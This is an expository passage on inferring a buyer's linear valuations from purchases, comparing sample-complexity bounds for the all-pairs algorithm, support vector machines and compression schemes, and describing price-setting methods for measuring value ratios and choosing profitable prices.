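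Dechter and colleagues prove that the shortest paths give the best possible bounds, because every number between the two bounds on a difference occurs in some solution. So the observer can't rule out any ratio of the buyer's values that lies within the chained bounds. For example, values of 6, 4 and 3 fit all three purchases and put $v_B/v_C$ at its lower bound of 1.33, while values of 3, 3 and 1 also fit and put it at its upper bound of 3. Dechter and colleagues also prove that, with these bounds, one can fill in the unknowns one at a time in any order and always find a value that fits those already chosen.

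### Testing whether any linear valuation fits

Multiplying the lower bounds along a chain that returns to its starting good gives a lower bound on the ratio of that good's value to itself. That ratio is 1, so if the product is more than 1, no linear valuation fits the purchases.

Suppose that on Thursday the prices are again 4, 2 and 2, and the buyer spends her budget of 4 on one unit of A. This implies that $v_A/v_B \ge 2$. But Wednesday's purchase implied that $v_A/v_B \le 1.5$, or $v_B/v_A \ge 1/1.5$. The two lower bounds multiply to about 1.33, more than 1, so no linear valuation explains both purchases, although a linear valuation could explain either purchase alone. A buyer with some other utility function could have made both, since Wednesday's basket would have cost about 4.67 on Thursday, more than her budget.

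Checking each pair of goods separately can miss a contradiction. If $v_A/v_B \ge 2$, $v_B/v_C \ge 2$ and $v_A/v_C \le 3$, no pair has contradictory bounds. But the lower bounds on the ratios around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A multiply to $2 \times 2 \times \tfrac13 \approx 1.33$, which is impossible because the ratios themselves must multiply to 1.

If no cycle multiplies to more than 1, we can construct a positive linear valuation that fits exactly. Let $v_i$ be the largest product of lower bounds along any chain that starts at good $i$, counting a chain with no steps as 1. A largest product exists because going round a cycle never increases the product, so only the finitely many chains without repeated goods matter. For any bound $L_{ij}$, putting good $i$ in front of the best chain from good $j$ gives a chain from $i$ with product $L_{ij}v_j$, so $v_i \ge L_{ij}v_j$, as the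 bound requires. Since these values satisfy every bound, each basket was a best choice under them if it used up the budget or contained everything in the shop. For the purchases from Monday to Wednesday, the construction gives values of 2, 1.33 and 1, which are 6, 4 and 3 divided by 3.

Dechter and colleagues give the logarithmic version of this result, in which no cycle may have negative length, and credit it to several earlier papers. To apply the test, the observer chains the bounds as before and checks whether the lower bound on the ratio of any good's value to itself exceeds 1.

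Purchases at a single set of prices can't fail the test if they use up the budget. The prices cancel around any cycle, for example in

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}\cdot\frac{p_B}{p_C}\cdot\frac{p_C}{p_A} = 1.$$

If a shop never changes its relative prices, its records will fit a linear valuation whatever the buyer does. Passing the test is therefore evidence about the buyer only if relative prices have changed. A product of exactly 1 still fixes the ratios between the goods in the cycle, because every bound around the cycle must then hold with equality.

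### The values that remain

Each purchase rules out part of the space of possible values. If we draw one axis per good, the values that satisfy $v_i - (p_i/p_j)v_j \ge 0$ fill a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The values that fit all the purchases form the intersection of these half-spaces with the region where no value is negative. This intersection is a convex cone, because if $v$ and $w$ fit the purchases, so do $v + w$ and $cv$ for any positive $c$.

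At the tip of the cone, every good is worth nothing. All baskets are then equally good, so this valuation would fit any purchases, and the observer has to exclude it. Balcan and colleagues make the values sum to 1 to fix the scale, which also excludes this valuation. Ahmadi and colleagues instead require the vector of values to have length 1.

*On visualization scaling, subeigenvectors and Kleene stars in max algebra* (Sergeev, Schneider and Butkovič, 2008) studies cones defined by inequalities of this form. It shows that if two lists of values are in the cone, so are their geometric average and the list that takes the larger of the two values for each good. It also gives a quick way to find every list in the cone. If each good's bound against itself is set to 1, every column in the table of chained lower bounds is a list of values that fits the purchases. In the example, A's column is proportional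 to (3, 2, 1), B's to (3, 3, 1) and C's to (6, 4, 3).

We can build every other list that fits by rescaling these columns and taking the largest value for each good. For instance, the rescaled columns (8, 5.33, 2.67), (6, 6, 2) and (6, 4, 3) give the buyer's true values, which are 8 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C.

For three goods, the lists of values that sum to 1 form a triangle, so we can measure how much each purchase rules out by area. Monday's purchase leaves one sixth of the triangle. Tuesday's reduces this to 1.7% and Wednesday's to 1.0%. The remaining region has four corners, at values proportional to (6, 4, 3), (2, 2, 1), (3, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1).

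More purchases can shrink this region, but no finite number will reduce it to a single point unless the buyer is exactly indifferent between two goods in some purchase. Without such ties, her true values satisfy every bound with room to spare, so values close enough to them also satisfy every bound. For example, values of 8.01, 6 and 3 fit all three purchases, just as 8, 6 and 3 do.

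## Predicting the next basket, and how many purchases that takes

After three purchases, the observer knows that a unit of A is worth between 1 and 1.5 units of B and between 2 and 3 units of C, and that a unit of B is worth between 1.33 and 3 units of C. Many different values fit these bounds, but on most days they all lead to the same prediction. Zadimoghaddam and Roth built a forecasting method on this fact and proved that, with $n$ goods, the number of purchases it needs grows roughly like $n^2$. Balcan and colleagues reduced this to roughly $n$ and showed that no method can do much better.

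### The all-pairs algorithm

Zadimoghaddam and Roth call their method the all-pairs algorithm, because it keeps bounds for every pair of goods. It has four steps:

1. Start every lower bound $L_{ij}$ at 0 and every upper bound $U_{ij}$ at infinity.
2. Tighten the bounds with each observed purchase, as in the last section, but only for pairs of goods of which the buyer took unequal amounts.
3. Choose any list of values $\hat v$ whose ratios all lie within the bounds.
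4. When a new price list and budget arrive, predict the basket that is best under $\hat v$.

Step 3 is a linear program. The condition $\hat v_i/\hat v_j \ge L_{ij}$ can be written as $\hat v_i - L_{ij}\hat v_j \ge 0$, which is linear in the unknown values. The condition that the values sum to 1 is also linear. There are $n$ unknowns and at most $n(n-1)$ inequalities, however long the record is. If the buyer has a linear valuation, a solution exists, such as the values of 6, 4 and 3 from the chained bounds in the last section.

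The new price ratios determine whether the prediction depends on the choice in step 3. If $p_i/p_j$ is below $L_{ij}$, every list the observer could have chosen ranks good $i$ above good $j$, and so does the buyer. If it is above $U_{ij}$, they all rank $j$ above $i$. If it is between the two bounds, some lists rank $i$ higher and others rank $j$ higher.

### Three predictions

Suppose the next day's prices for A, B and C are 2, 2.4 and 2, and the buyer has 3.2 to spend. A costs less than B and is worth at least as much, so A ranks above B. A costs the same as C and is worth at least twice as much, so A also ranks above C. B costs 1.2 times as much as C and, by the chained bound, is worth at least 1.33 times as much, so B ranks above C. The observer therefore predicts that she will buy all of A for 2 and spend the remaining 1.2 on half of B. She does buy this basket, $(1, 0.5, 0)$.

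Now suppose the prices are 2.5, 2 and 2, and she has 5 to spend. A costs 1.25 times as much as B, which is between the bounds of 1 and 1.5, so the observer can't tell which of the two she ranks higher. But both rank above C, and together they cost 4.5, so she will buy all of both and spend the remaining 0.5 on a quarter of C. The observer can therefore predict the basket $(1, 1, 0.25)$ with certainty, without knowing how she ranks A and B.

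With only 3 to spend at the same prices, she can't afford both A and B, so her basket depends on which comes first. She buys all of A and a quarter of B if A comes first, or all of B and two fifths of A if B does. An observer who chose the values 6, 4 and 3 in step 3 predicts the first basket, and one who chose 3, 3 and 1 predicts the second, though both choices fit the record. By her true values, A gives 3.2 units of value per unit of money and B gives 3, so she buys $(1, 0.25, 0)$.

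Whichever basket the observer predicted, this purchase shows that A is worth at least 1.25 units of B, which halves the range for that ratio.

### How many purchases are enough

A wrong prediction always narrows the bounds, and this is what makes it possible to count how many purchases the observer needs. Suppose again that every day's prices and budget come from the same unknown distribution. Zadimoghaddam and Roth, whose single number $\delta$ is both the error rate and the failure probability, prove that a number of purchases of order $n^2\ln(n^2/\delta)/\delta$ is enough. The argument also works without a hidden constant, so that

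$$m \ge \frac{n^2}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{n^2}{\delta}$$

purchases suffice. We again assume that ties have probability zero.

The proof handles each ordered pair of goods, $i$ and $j$, separately. A day is relevant to the pair if the buyer takes more of $i$ than of $j$. On every relevant day $p_i/p_j$ is at most $v_i/v_j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the highest such price ratio on any relevant day so far. On a new relevant day, the observer can rank the pair wrongly only if the price ratio exceeds $L_{ij}$.

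Records become rare as the observations accumulate. Choose a ratio $a_{ij}$ high enough that a random day is relevant to the pair and has $p_i/p_j \ge a_{ij}$ with probability exactly $\delta/n^2$. These days form the top slice for the pair. (If relevant days are rarer than $\delta/n^2$ to begin with, the pair can't cause many errors and needs no further attention.) The chance that none of the $m$ observed days falls in the slice is

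$$\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{n^2}\right)^m \le e^{-m\delta/n^2} \le \frac{\delta}{n^2},$$

where the last step uses the value of $m$ above. If at least one observed day does fall in the slice, then $L_{ij} \ge a_{ij}$. From then on, a new day can beat the record only if it also falls in the slice, so the pair causes an error with probability at most $\delta/n^2$.

The proof combines the pairs using the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. There are fewer than $n^2$ ordered pairs, so the chance that the record misses the slice of at least one pair is below $\delta$. If it misses none, the chance that a new day leads to an error on at least one pair is also below $\delta$. On all other days, the guess ranks every good the buyer took more of above every good she took less of. The observer then gets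 her real basket by buying down the list, so the prediction is right.

If we want an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the same proof gives $(n^2/\varepsilon)\ln(n^2/\delta)$.

### What the pairwise argument wastes

For ten goods and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 15,200 purchases, or more than 41 years of daily shopping. The proof assigns each of the 90 ordered pairs an error allowance of 1 in 2,000 and requires the record to contain at least one day from each of the 90 slices.

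This is wasteful because the pairs are related. A single purchase can rank as many as 29 pairs at once. An observer who has overvalued good A may also rank it wrongly against B, C and D on the same day. That makes only one prediction wrong, but the union bound counts three errors. The proof also requires a direct observation for each pair, although chaining can bound one pair using purchases that involved other pairs.

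Most of this waste is in the proof rather than in the algorithm. We can instead count the different sets of predictions the observer could make over $2m$ days. Two lists of values give different predictions only if, for some day and some pair of goods, the day's price ratio lies between the two lists' value ratios for that pair. This gives fewer than $mn^2$ boundaries in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and $K$ flat boundaries cut such a space into at most $(eK/(n-1))^{n-1}$ regions. The classical argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis then shows that on the order of $(n\log(n/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ purchases are enough for any rule that fits the whole record, including the all-pairs algorithm.

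Zadimoghaddam and Roth removed a factor of $n$ in a different way, by letting the observer learn more from the buyer. The observer proposes a basket, and the buyer accepts it if it is worth nearly as much to her as the best one. Otherwise, she names every pair of goods for which one gives clearly more value per unit of money than the other at the day's prices. The observer draws each guess of her values at random from the region still consistent with her answers, and each rejection shrinks that region. Ignoring logarithms, this takes $n/\delta^3$ rounds instead of $n^2/\delta$ purchases, which is an improvement only if $n$ exceeds $1/\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.05$, that means more than 400 goods.

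### Treating the basket as a label

Balcan and colleagues get the better dependence on $n$ from ordinary purchases by treating the problem as multi-class classification. In this kind of problem, a program learns to assign the right label to each case, such as the right letter to each picture of handwriting. Here the case is a price list with a budget, and the label is the entire basket. The observer scores every possible basket and predicts the one with the highest score.

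The first step is to cut down the set of possible baskets. A basket is admissible if it uses up the budget and contains at most one good in part, or if it contains everything in the shop and the buyer can afford it all. Ties aside, her real basket is always admissible. On Monday, with prices of 4, 2 and 2 and a budget of 5, only five baskets are admissible.

Each basket then gets an encoding, a list of $n$ numbers from which the observer computes the score:

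$$\Psi\big((p,B),x\big) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \text{ is admissible},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score is $\hat v \cdot \Psi$, which for an admissible basket is its worth under the guessed values. A family of prediction rules that each choose the label with the highest score of this form, with $n$ adjustable weights, is an $n$-dimensional linear class. The encoding helps the observer because results about such classes depend on the number of weights, not on the number of labels, which can be enormous.

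The observer now needs a rule for choosing one guess among all those that fit. Balcan and colleagues use the support vector machine, a standard method that keeps the right label as far ahead of the wrong ones as possible. If $x_t$ is the basket from day $t$, the method solves

$$\min_{\hat v}\; \|\hat v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat v \cdot (x_t - y) \ge 1$$

for every observed day $t$ and every other admissible basket $y$ on that day. (The inadmissible baskets add only the condition that $x_t$ must itself be worth at least 1.) Without the minimisation, the observer could satisfy the constraints by multiplying any strictly fitting list by a large number. Keeping $\hat v$ short makes the lead of 1 as large as possible relative to the size of the values. The restriction to admissible baskets matters here, because the full set of affordable baskets includes some that are arbitrarily close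 to the real one, and no guess could put the real basket a fixed amount ahead of those.

For the three purchases from Monday to Wednesday, we can solve this by hand. Three of the constraints decide the answer:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Monday, against } (0.25, 1, 1):&\quad \tfrac12 \hat v_A - \hat v_C \ge 1,\\
\text{Tuesday, against } (1, 0, 0.5):&\quad \tfrac12 \hat v_C - \tfrac16 \hat v_A \ge 1,\\
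\text{Wednesday, against } (1, 0.5, 0):&\quad \tfrac12 \hat v_B - \tfrac13 \hat v_A \ge 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two constraints force $\hat v_A$ to be at least 18 and $\hat v_C$ at least 8, and the third then forces $\hat v_B$ to be at least 14. The values 18, 14 and 8 also satisfy all the other constraints, so they are the solution. If we rescale them to sum to 17, as the true values do, they become 7.65, 5.95 and 3.4, compared with true values of 8, 6 and 3. The table shows the scores of Monday's admissible baskets under these values.

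| Admissible basket on Monday | Worth under values of 18, 14 and 8 |
|---|---|
| (0.75, 1, 0), the real one | 27.5 |
| (0.25, 1, 1) | 26.5 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 25 |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 22 |
| (0.75, 0, 1) | 21.5 |

This guess also allows a prediction that the bounds alone could not justify. At prices of 2.5, 2 and 2, the guess gives A 7.2 units of value per unit of money and B 7, so the observer predicts that the buyer will choose $(1, 0.25, 0)$ with a budget of 3. The prediction is correct, though the margin between A and B is small.

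### Finding the second-best basket

We can list every admissible basket when there are three goods, but not when there are thirty. If thirty goods cost 1 each and the buyer has 15.5 to spend, there are more than two billion admissible baskets, and each basket adds a constraint for every day with those prices.

A program can solve the minimisation without the full list of constraints, as long as it can test a trial guess and, if the guess fails, find one constraint that it breaks. For each observed day, it is enough to compare the purchased basket with the best other admissible basket under the guess. If the purchased basket's value is higher by at least 1, it is also at least 1 higher than the value of every other admissible basket. If the purchased basket ranks first under the guess, the comparison is with the second-best basket. Otherwise, it is with the basket that ranks first.

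Balcan and colleagues prove that the second-best basket differs from the best one by a single transfer of money from one good to another. The baskets that use up the budget form a convex shape with flat faces, and the admissible baskets are its corners. Every corner except the best has an edge leading to a better corner, so the second-best corner must be joined to the best one by an edge, along which only two quantities change.

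Suppose the best basket contains one good in part, called the marginal good. Then the marginal good must be one of the two goods that money moves between. Otherwise the new basket would either contain two goods in part or exchange two whole goods when another transfer would lose less value. Money moves either from the marginal good to an unbought good or from a good bought in full to the marginal good, until one of the two quantities reaches 0 or 1. That leaves $n-1$ baskets to check. For Monday's basket there are two. Moving money from A to C gives $(0.25, 1, 1)$, and moving money from B to A gives $(1, 0.5, 0)$.

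When the money runs out exactly at the end of a unit, Balcan and colleagues check only transfers to the next good on the list, which can miss the second-best basket. Suppose three goods cost 10, 10 and 1, the guessed values are 10, 9 and 0.8, and the budget is 10. The best basket is one unit of the first good, worth 10. Moving all the money to the second good gives a basket worth 9, but moving 1 to the third good gives 0.9 units of the first and all of the third, worth 9.8. Checking every transfer from a bought good to an unbought one avoids the error and takes at most $n^2/4$ comparisons. When budgets follow a density, the money runs out exactly at the end of a unit with probability zero.

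### Why a few purchases decide the guess

The number of purchases needed comes from Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014). Their method for linear classes finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the differences $x_t - y$ between purchased baskets and their rivals. Balcan and colleagues proved that this vector equals the support vector solution up to a common factor, so the two methods make the same predictions.

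Carathéodory's theorem implies that the shortest vector is a weighted average of at most $n$ of the differences. These come from at most $n$ purchases, and the observer would make the same guess without the rest of the record. In the example with three goods, all three purchases are needed. If the buyer then makes the first of the three predicted purchases, $(1, 0.5, 0)$ at prices of 2, 2.4 and 2, adding it to the record leaves the guess at 18, 14 and 8, because its closest rival under that guess, $(1, 0, 0.6)$, is already worth 2.2 less.

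A rule that reduces a record to a few observations, from which one can rebuild a guess that fits the whole record, is a compression scheme. A guess of this kind is hard to get right by luck. Pick any $n$ of the $m$ days in advance and build the guess from those alone. The other $m - n$ days had no part in it, so they are a fair test. If the guess is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new days, it passes the test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-n}$. The observer doesn't know in advance which $n$ days will matter, but there are only $\binom{m}{n}$ possibilities, so by the union bound the chance of ending up with a bad guess is at most

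$$\binom{m}{n}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-n}.$$

This falls below $\delta$ once $m$ is of order

$$\frac{n\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is the bound that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove for linear classes and Balcan and colleagues apply to the buyer. The $n^2$ has become $n$ because the union bound now runs over sets of decisive days, and the allowance for error no longer has to be split among pairs of goods.

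This argument does not depend on how the buyer finds her best basket. Balcan and colleagues point out that the same number of purchases is therefore enough when the shop gives bulk discounts or sells only whole units, provided the set of admissible baskets is adjusted to match. The computation may be slower, because finding the best and second-best baskets can itself be a hard problem in these cases.

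Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also show that the choice among guesses that fit the record can matter. For some encodings, a learner that makes an unlucky choice needs more observations by a factor of the logarithm of the number of labels. For the linear buyer, the counting argument above limits the increase from an arbitrary choice to roughly a factor of $\log n$.

### Removing the last logarithm

The factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comes from the number of ways to choose $n$ days out of $m$, which grows with $m$. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues removed this factor for support vector machines with two labels in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), solving a problem that had been open since 1974. Their proof uses a stable compression scheme, meaning that dropping a purchase the scheme didn't select leaves the guess unchanged.

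Their proof divides the $m$ days into $2n$ blocks. The decisive days number at most $n$, so they all fall within some set of $n$ blocks. Because the scheme is stable, the observer would have arrived at the same guess from those blocks alone, and the other half of the record is then a fair test. The number of ways to choose $n$ blocks out of $2n$ is less than $4^n$ and doesn't depend on $m$. With this smaller number in the union bound, the error rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, below

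$$\frac{2}{m-2n}\left(n\ln 4 + \ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The proof uses only whether each prediction is right or wrong, so it also applies when the predictions are baskets. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) states its general results on stable schemes for any set of labels.

Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, reach a slightly better bound by a shorter route. Their setting is any choice that maximises a linear objective, and the observer may use any rule that picks the unique minimum of a convex function over the values that fit the record. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate is then at most

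$$\frac{2}{m}\left(n + \ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

This applies almost directly to the all-pairs algorithm. The observer keeps the same bounds and changes only step 3, choosing the values within the bounds that sum to 1 and are closest to equal, rather than any values within them. The bound on the number of purchases then drops from order $n^2\log(n^2/\delta)$ to order $n + \log(1/\delta)$, both divided by $\varepsilon$. In the example, this rule picks values proportional to 6, 5 and 3. It would have wrongly predicted $(0.4, 1, 0)$ on the day the bounds left open, so a good guarantee over many days does not rule out an error on a particular day.

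The result of Fatemi and colleagues guarantees only that the buyer's real basket is among the best under the guessed values. A guess that made many baskets equally good would satisfy this without predicting anything. Such ties have probability zero if prices have a density and the guess gives every good some value. For problems where ties persist, Fatemi and colleagues propose choosing values as far as possible from any tie, much as a support vector machine does.

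### Why no method can do much better

Zadimoghaddam and Roth knew that the number of purchases must grow at least in proportion to $n$, but they left open where it falls between $n$ and $n^2$. Balcan and colleagues settled this with a lower bound based on $n-1$ price lists, one for each good $j$ from 2 to $n$. On list $j$, goods 1 and $j$ cost 1 each, and every other good costs 10. The budget is always 1.

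Suppose the buyer values good 1 at 1 and each of the other goods at either 2 or $\tfrac12$. (Balcan and colleagues print 1 as the lower value, which would tie good $j$ with good 1. Any lower number removes the tie.) On list $j$, good 1 gives her 1 unit of value per unit of money, good $j$ gives 2 or $\tfrac12$, and the rest give at most 0.2. She spends her whole budget on good $j$ if she values it at 2, and on good 1 otherwise. An observer therefore learns from her purchase on list $j$ how she values good $j$, but nothing about the others. All $2^{n-1}$ combinations of values are possible, so an observer who has never seen her shop from list $j$ can only guess what she will buy from it.

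To make most of the lists rare, suppose the shop uses list 2 on most days and each of the other $n-2$ lists with probability $4\varepsilon/(n-2)$, for a total of $4\varepsilon$. A coin toss for each good decides the buyer's values. After $(n-2)/(8\varepsilon)$ purchases, the shop has used a rare list about $(n-2)/2$ times, so on average at least half of the rare lists have never come up. The observer gets half of those wrong, which gives an average error rate of at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 4\varepsilon = \varepsilon$. A wrongly predicted basket is always worth less to the buyer than the one she would choose, since the two possible baskets never have the same value to her. The number of purchases must therefore grow at least in proportion to $n/\varepsilon$.

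The dependence on $\delta$ comes from a single rare list. If the shop uses this list with probability just over $\varepsilon$, the list fails to appear in $m$ days with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and the observer then guesses wrongly half the time. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, keeping the risk of a wrong guess below $\delta$ takes about 45 purchases, even with only two or three goods. Combining the two arguments gives Balcan and colleagues' lower bound of order $(n - 1 + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. The bounds of Bousquet and colleagues and of Fatemi and colleagues match it up to a constant.

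Zadimoghaddam and Roth also left open whether some general measure could give the number of purchases needed for any kind of buyer, as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does for problems with two labels. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proposed a candidate, now called the DS dimension. For a buyer, it is the largest number of days for which some finite collection of valuations has this property: for any valuation in the collection and any of the days, another valuation in the collection predicts a different basket on that day and the same baskets on all the others. The $2^{n-1}$ valuations above have this property for the $n-1$ price lists, because changing the value of good $j$ changes only the basket on list $j$. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026) establishes that the number of observations needed is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is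 the DS dimension. For the linear buyer, $d$ must therefore be of order $n$.

### The bounds in numbers

For ten goods, an error rate of 5% and a failure probability of 5%, the two formulas compare as follows if we ignore constants:

$$\frac{n^2\ln(n^2/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \approx 15{,}200, \qquad \frac{n\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \approx 660.$$

The comparison slightly favours the second formula, because the first holds with a constant of 1 and the second may need a larger one. The table therefore also includes bounds with known constants.

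| Method and argument | Number of purchases $m$ that is enough | For $n = 10$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs algorithm, pair by pair | $\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{n^2}{\delta}$ | 15,200 |
| Support vector machine, choosing $n$ days out of $m$ | any $m$ with $\binom{m}{n}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-n} \le \delta$ | 1,150 |
| Support vector machine, choosing blocks (Bousquet and colleagues) | $2n + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(n\ln 4 + \ln\frac1\delta\right)$ | 695 |
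| Values within the bounds closest to equal (Fatemi and colleagues) | $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(n + \ln\frac1\delta\right)$ | 520 |

Fatemi and colleagues also give an exact condition behind their simple formula. The number of days must be large enough that an event with probability $\varepsilon$ on each day would happen fewer than $n$ times with probability at most $\delta$. In this case, 311 purchases are enough.

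The gap widens with the number of goods. For a hundred goods and the same accuracy, the pairwise formula gives about 2.4 million purchases, and the formula of Balcan and colleagues gives about 6,000. All of these numbers are worst-case guarantees that assume the observer has no control over the prices. An observer who can choose the prices needs far fewer purchases.

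## Measuring ratios by choosing the prices

With random prices, a purchase narrows the range for a pair of goods only if their price ratio falls inside that range. An observer who sets the prices can put the price ratio in the middle of the range on every visit, so each purchase cuts the range in half.

### Binary search on one ratio

To find how many units of B a unit of A is worth to the buyer, the observer in Balcan and colleagues' method fixes the price of B at 1, varies the price of A, and makes every other good too expensive to be worth buying. The budget on each visit equals the lower of the two prices, so the buyer spends all of it on whichever of A and B gives her more value per unit of money. If she buys A at price $p$, then $v_A/v_B \ge p$, and if she buys B, then $v_A/v_B \le p$.

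The table shows the search for the buyer with values of 8, 6 and 3. At the start, the ratio is known to be between 0 and 4. Good B always gives the buyer 6 units of value per unit of money.

| Price of A | Value per unit of money from A | She buys | Range left for $v_A/v_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | B | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 8 | A | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.33 | B | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 6.4 | A | 1.25 to 1.5 |
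| 1.375 | 5.82 | B | 1.25 to 1.375 |

Five purchases narrow the possible ratios to a range 0.125 wide, which contains the true ratio of about 1.33. The budget needs to be small because a buyer with 3 to spend on the first visit would have bought a whole unit of both goods, which would not reveal how she values one against the other. The other goods need high prices because she might otherwise spend all her money on them and buy neither A nor B.

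The search fails if B is worth nothing to her, since the ratio then doesn't exist. Balcan and colleagues rule this out with one purchase at the start, in which every good costs 1 and she has enough money for all of them. They assume she takes the cheapest of her best baskets, so she leaves out exactly the goods that are worthless to her.

### From a narrow range to an exact ratio

Halving never narrows the range to a single number, so an exact answer again depends on knowing that the values come from a limited list.

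Suppose the observer knows that the buyer's values are whole numbers from 1 to 8. The only ratios of such numbers between 1.25 and 1.375 are 5/4 and 4/3. On a sixth visit, with A priced at 1.3125, the buyer gets about 6.10 units of value per unit of money from A and buys it. That rules out 5/4, so the ratio is exactly 4/3.

More generally, if the values are whole numbers from 1 to $N$, two different ratios $a/b$ and $c/d$ satisfy

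$$\left|\frac{a}{b} - \frac{c}{d}\right| = \frac{|ad - bc|}{bd} \ge \frac{1}{N^2},$$

because $ad - bc$ is a whole number other than zero. Once the range is shorter than $1/N^2$, it contains only one possible ratio. Starting from a range of 0 to $N$, this takes about $3\log_2 N$ purchases. For ten goods with values up to 1,000, the observer needs about 30 purchases for each ratio and 270 for all nine.

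Balcan and colleagues state the result in terms of $\ell$, the number of binary digits needed to write down the values. The observer can recover all the ratios exactly from a number of purchases proportional to $n\ell$. Each halving of the range takes only one more purchase per ratio. With random prices, by contrast, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of purchases needed.

### Searching with several buyers at once

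A seller can run a similar search while seeing only how much money a group of buyers spends on each good. Suppose buyers can buy any amount of a good, so each spends her whole budget on the good at the top of her list. One buyer has 10 to spend and values a unit of A at 4/3 units of B. Another has 5 to spend and values a unit of A at 2 units of B. If B costs 1 and every other good is priced too high for either to choose, together they spend 15 on A when its price is below 4/3, 5 when it is between 4/3 and 2, and nothing when it is above 2. The prices at which spending on A drops are the two buyers' ratios, and the sizes of the drops are their budgets.

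In *Learning Market Parameters using Aggregate Demand Queries*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2016) also work out which ratios belong to the same buyer. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of goods. They start with one good, price the others too high for anyone to buy, and bring them in one at a time, each time discarding the combinations that account for none of the spending. For $N$ buyers and $n$ goods, this takes on the order of $N^2n + Nn\ell$ price lists. The seller can never distinguish two buyers with the same ratios from one buyer with their combined budget.

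### Searching with capped prices

Multiplying all the prices and the budget by the same number leaves the buyer's choices unchanged. A merchant who can't change the buyer's budget can therefore still use the search of Balcan and colleagues if prices can go high enough. With a budget of 5, for example, the merchant could start by charging 10 for A, 5 for B and 5,000 for C.

A cap on prices removes this option. Amin and colleagues set the cap at 1, because a merchant with no cap could maximise profit by charging infinitely high prices. Their merchant can't price a good out of reach, so it has to measure the ratios by making other goods cheaper.

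Suppose the buyer with values of 8, 6 and 3 has a budget of 1.5. The method has three steps:

1. **Find the marginal good.** The merchant charges 1 for everything. The buyer takes all of A and half of B, so B is the marginal good.
2. **Measure the unbought goods.** The merchant keeps A and B at 1 and searches for the price at which she starts buying C. This happens just below 0.5, where C starts to give her more value per unit of money than B. So $v_C/v_B = 0.5$.
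3. **Measure the goods she buys in full.** The merchant now knows that B is worth twice as much as C, and makes them equally attractive by charging twice as much for B. The merchant then lowers both prices together, from 1 and 0.5, while keeping A at 1. At 0.75 and 0.375, all three goods tie. Just below those prices, she buys B and C first and has only about 0.375 left for A. The drop from a whole unit of A to part of one shows that $v_B/v_A = 0.75$.

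If her budget were a whole number, she would buy only whole units in step 1, and no good would be marginal. The merchant would then lower the price of an unbought good until she gave up some of another good to buy it. The good she gave up would be the least valuable of those she had been buying.

In step 3, lowering the price of B alone would have worked with a budget of 1.5 but not 1.9. With 1.9, the buyer could have bought B for 0.75 and still afforded a whole unit of A, so the merchant would have seen no change in her purchases when B became better value than A. Making C as attractive as B means she spends another 0.375 before buying A, which leaves her too little for a whole unit of it.

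With more goods, the merchant repeats step 3, adding each newly measured good to those whose prices fall together. The next good to drop below a whole unit is always the least valuable of those still unmeasured. Amin and colleagues look for the point where the good leaves the basket altogether, but the point where it drops to part of a unit gives the same ratio. If the values are multiples of a grid step $g$ and no greater than 1, the method takes on the order of $n\log(1/g)$ purchases. The method of Balcan and colleagues takes the same order of purchases, since writing down such a value takes about $\log_2(1/g)$ binary digits.

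### Goods she buys at every permitted price

An earlier example showed that with a budget of 2.5, the buyer takes all of A and B at any permitted prices, so her purchases cannot show how she values A relative to B. The merchant finds this out when the search for B fails. When every good costs 1, the buyer also takes half of C. If the merchant lowers the price of C to just below 0.5, C gives her more value for the money than B, but she can now buy all three goods for slightly less than 2.5, so she still takes all of B. Lowering the price of C further only leaves her with more unspent money.

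The search can stop at the first good that the buyer purchases in full at any permitted prices, because she also purchases every more valuable good in full. The ratios between these goods never affect what she buys, so the merchant charges 1 for each of them and needs the measured ratios only to price the other goods.

### Turning ratios into profitable prices

Suppose the buyer again has 1.5 to spend, and a unit of A costs the merchant 0.8 to supply, while a unit of B or C costs 0.1. She always spends her whole budget, so the merchant's profit is 1.5 minus the cost of supplying what she buys. When every price is 1, she buys all of A and half of B, which cost the merchant 0.85 and leave a profit of 0.65.

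The merchant can do better by getting the buyer to spend more on the goods that are cheap to supply. If he prices A at 1, B slightly below 0.75 and C slightly below 0.375, she buys all of B and C first and then about 0.375 of a unit of A. Supplying these goods costs him about 0.5, so his profit rises to about 1.

Amin and colleagues prove that the merchant needs to consider only $n$ price lists, one for each good $k$, with prices

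$$p_i = \min\left(\frac{v_i}{v_k},\, 1\right).$$

On list $k$, every good worth no more than good $k$ ties with it in value per unit of price, and every more valuable good costs 1 and ranks higher. The list for good A has prices of 1, 0.75 and 0.375. The lists for B and C each give a profit of 0.65.

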